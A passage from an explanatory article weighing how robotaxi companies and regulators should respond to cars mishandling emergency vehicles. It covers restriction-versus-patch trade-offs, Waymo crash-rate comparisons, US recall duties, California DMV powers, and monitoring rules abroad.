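The long restriction is the best of these options if each day of restriction does less harm than one mishandled encounter. If each day does as much harm as one to four mishandled encounters, the short restriction is best. If it does more harm than four, the company should patch and retrain without restricting its cars. If it does as much harm as five, the long restriction is worse than waiting 40 days for the retrained model.

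New errors can also change which option is best. The patch prevents three failures a day, so if it introduces more than three equally serious ones a day, the company would do better to keep the old software until the retrained model is ready.

A patch can reach that limit more easily than it might seem, because emergency vehicles are rare and the patch affects all driving. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day, three new errors a day is one in about 3,300 hours of driving. Lowering the detection threshold could easily cause false braking more often than that. Retraining carries a similar risk, since a new model can misread cases that the old one got right.

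### The human drivers who would take over

Withdrawing robotaxis sends many of their passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for average human drivers in the same cities. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance.

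These rates allow a rough estimate of the harm a restriction could cause. In the 60-day example, restricting the cars for 40 days leads to 55 fewer failures than patching and then retraining. Suppose the restriction also cancels 50,000 miles of robotaxi trips a day, and human drivers cover all those miles instead. Over 40 days, that is two million miles and about six extra injury crashes. The restriction would then reduce injury crashes overall only if more than about one in nine of the 55 avoided failures would have caused one.

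If the restriction cancels only 5,000 miles a day, the break-even falls to about one in 90. The calculation leaves out the harm to a patient who waits longer for an ambulance. It also assumes that nobody takes a bus or stays home instead.

An independent study supports Waymo's general claim. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, so its uncertainty range from chance alone is about 60% to 76%.

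Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but they show that the result for one city can vary widely depending on what researchers count.

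Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average for human drivers includes distracted, tired and impaired people. A passenger who switches from a robotaxi to a taxi probably gets a sober driver, so switching may add less risk than the average suggests. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to injure fewer people.

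Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so we can't use the 82% figure to judge whether California made travel safer or more dangerous when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026.

### Why a good average does not settle the question

Crash averages are a poor measure of how robotaxis respond to emergency crews, because a car can block an ambulance without a crash. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. It groups results by crash type, such as crashes at intersections or with cyclists, but has no category for emergency vehicles.

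The benefits and the risk also fall on different people. Fewer crashes help passengers and other road users across a city, while failures at emergency scenes endanger firefighters, police officers and patients, who did not choose to rely on the cars. Human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, as NHTSA (2026) notes in its July letter to developers, and a clean driving record does not exempt them.

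It is unclear whether withdrawing robotaxis would help emergency crews. Defenders of robotaxis can argue that human drivers also block ambulances, and that cancelled robotaxi trips put more of those drivers on the road. A fair comparison would use the share of encounters with emergency vehicles that robotaxis and human drivers each mishandle, but nobody appears to have published that figure for either.

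Even so, the cars' good average safety record is a much better argument against withdrawing a whole fleet than against a narrow restriction. Waymo's figures imply one fewer injury crash for about every 320,000 miles that its cars drive in place of people. Routing the cars around a fire for one night to protect the crew might remove only a few hundred miles of service, and almost none of that benefit.

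### When a US maker must report a defect

US recall law also applies to individual faults, so a fleet can have a defect even if it is safer than human drivers overall. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, as NHTSA reminded Tesla in October 2021.

The words "should have known" matter because a company can learn about a fault in stages. Waymo decided to send out its school bus hotfix about a month before it decided on a recall. Its filing was roughly on time if the five days ran from the recall decision, but about a month late if they ran from the hotfix decision. NHTSA does not appear to have accused Waymo of filing late.

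A maker must file a recall notice for a defect even if it has already fixed it with an over-the-air update, whether that update is a patch or a retrained model. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) concerns this requirement. An update that only improves a product that has no defect does not need a recall.

The difficulty is deciding which kind of update it is. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) set out its tests:

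- Software counts as vehicle equipment, and so do later updates to it.
- A product has a defect if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including failures that result from foreseeable misuse. "Significant" can be far below a large percentage.
- NHTSA can find a defect from the record of failures alone, without an engineering explanation.
- If the cause is known, a defect can exist before anything has failed on the road.
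- The risk is unreasonable if the defect will probably lead to more than a negligible number of crashes or injuries. For a serious hazard, even a very small number can be enough.

The third test is important for neural networks because engineers can seldom explain exactly why a model misses an ambulance. If the misses keep happening, a company can't use the lack of an explanation as a reason to delay a recall.

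The tests still leave many cases unclear. Almost every retrained model will recognise a few emergency vehicles that the old one missed, so if each improvement required a recall, companies would have to file one with nearly every release. The bulletin gives no number of misses at which an ordinary limitation becomes a defect. NHTSA considers how often the product fails, how similar products perform and how much harm the failures cause.

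### What NHTSA and California can order

NHTSA can demand information, impose civil penalties, determine that a car has a safety defect and order the maker to recall it. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (NHTSA, 2020) lists a federal ban on selling or leasing new vehicles with a known defect. The ban puts much more pressure on a company that sells cars than on a robotaxi operator that keeps its own. NHTSA does not issue general operating permits for driverless cars, so it cannot suspend them.

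California's DMV does issue permits, which lets it act faster. Under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can limit where a fleet drives, cut its hours, or require a test driver or support worker in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must provide within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

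The DMV can also immediately suspend any car whose driving system is under an open NHTSA recall. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed its November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes, so the rule appears to let the DMV take all the recalled cars in California off city streets too.

This power could encourage a company to delay filing a recall until its fix is ready, because it risks losing its service in California if it files earlier. The five-day federal deadline discourages that delay. The company must also send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, so it can't put off telling the state.

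In California, a company with a deployment permit can apparently release a retrained perception model without the DMV's prior approval. The company needs approval for seven kinds of change, such as operating on a new type of road, at new hours or with a new vehicle model, and retraining is not on the list. For most robotaxis, a change that needs approval requires at least 25,000 miles of testing and an updated safety case, which is a documented argument that the cars are safe enough.

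Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules let the DMV revoke a permit for "unreasonable risk" but do not define the term, which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. It also reports that the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court, and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements.

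### Duties to monitor cars in service

A recall can start only after somebody notices the fault. In its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA told makers they have a continuing obligation to look for safety risks, including those that emerge after a car has been operating safely. But NHTSA did not tell them how, and the reporting duties in its standing order apply only to crashes. A maker therefore has no specific federal duty to count the emergency vehicles its cars fail to recognize.

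David Harkey, president of IIHS, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". One reason is the lack of mileage data. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies in its data.

European rules emphasize monitoring more. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents in the field and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets reporting duties for fully automated vehicles in service.

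Europe also has stricter controls on updates. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, but in Europe an authority has to approve each type. Under UN Regulation 156, a maker must assess whether a software update affects an approved system and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing it. That check may catch a patch that would introduce new errors, but it takes time. In the 60-day example, each day the patch is delayed adds three mishandled encounters.

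In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform, and it lets ministers suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The Act's safety standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is more demanding than the average driver used in the American crash comparisons. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

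China's approach to updates is closer to the American rule. In a February 2025 notice, its industry and market regulators told carmakers to register over-the-air updates with them and not to use updates to hide defects.

### Cars that the company does not own

A robotaxi operator decides when its cars get an update. A carmaker must offer the recall remedy for cars it has sold, but US law does not require private owners to install it. Two years after Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall, nearly all the cars had received the remedy, but 23,728 still had not.

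Slow uptake can cause more failures than incomplete uptake. If the patch in the 60-day example is ready on day five but owners install it at an even pace over the next 30 days, there are 180 failures instead of 135. If one owner in ten also never installs it, the total rises to 192.

In California, if a customer's self-driving car has a released and validated safety update waiting, the maker must not let the car drive itself on public roads until the update is installed. The owner can still drive it by hand if it has a steering wheel and pedals. The rule does not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, whose owners can keep using old software unless the maker switches the function off.

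Switching off a Level 2 function does less harm to the user than withdrawing a robotaxi. The owner loses a convenience, and perhaps something they paid extra for, but can still make the trip. The safety argument for leaving the function on is also weaker, because Waymo's figures describe cars with no human driver, and Tesla's telemetry is too incomplete to show whether people crash more or less often without Autopilot.
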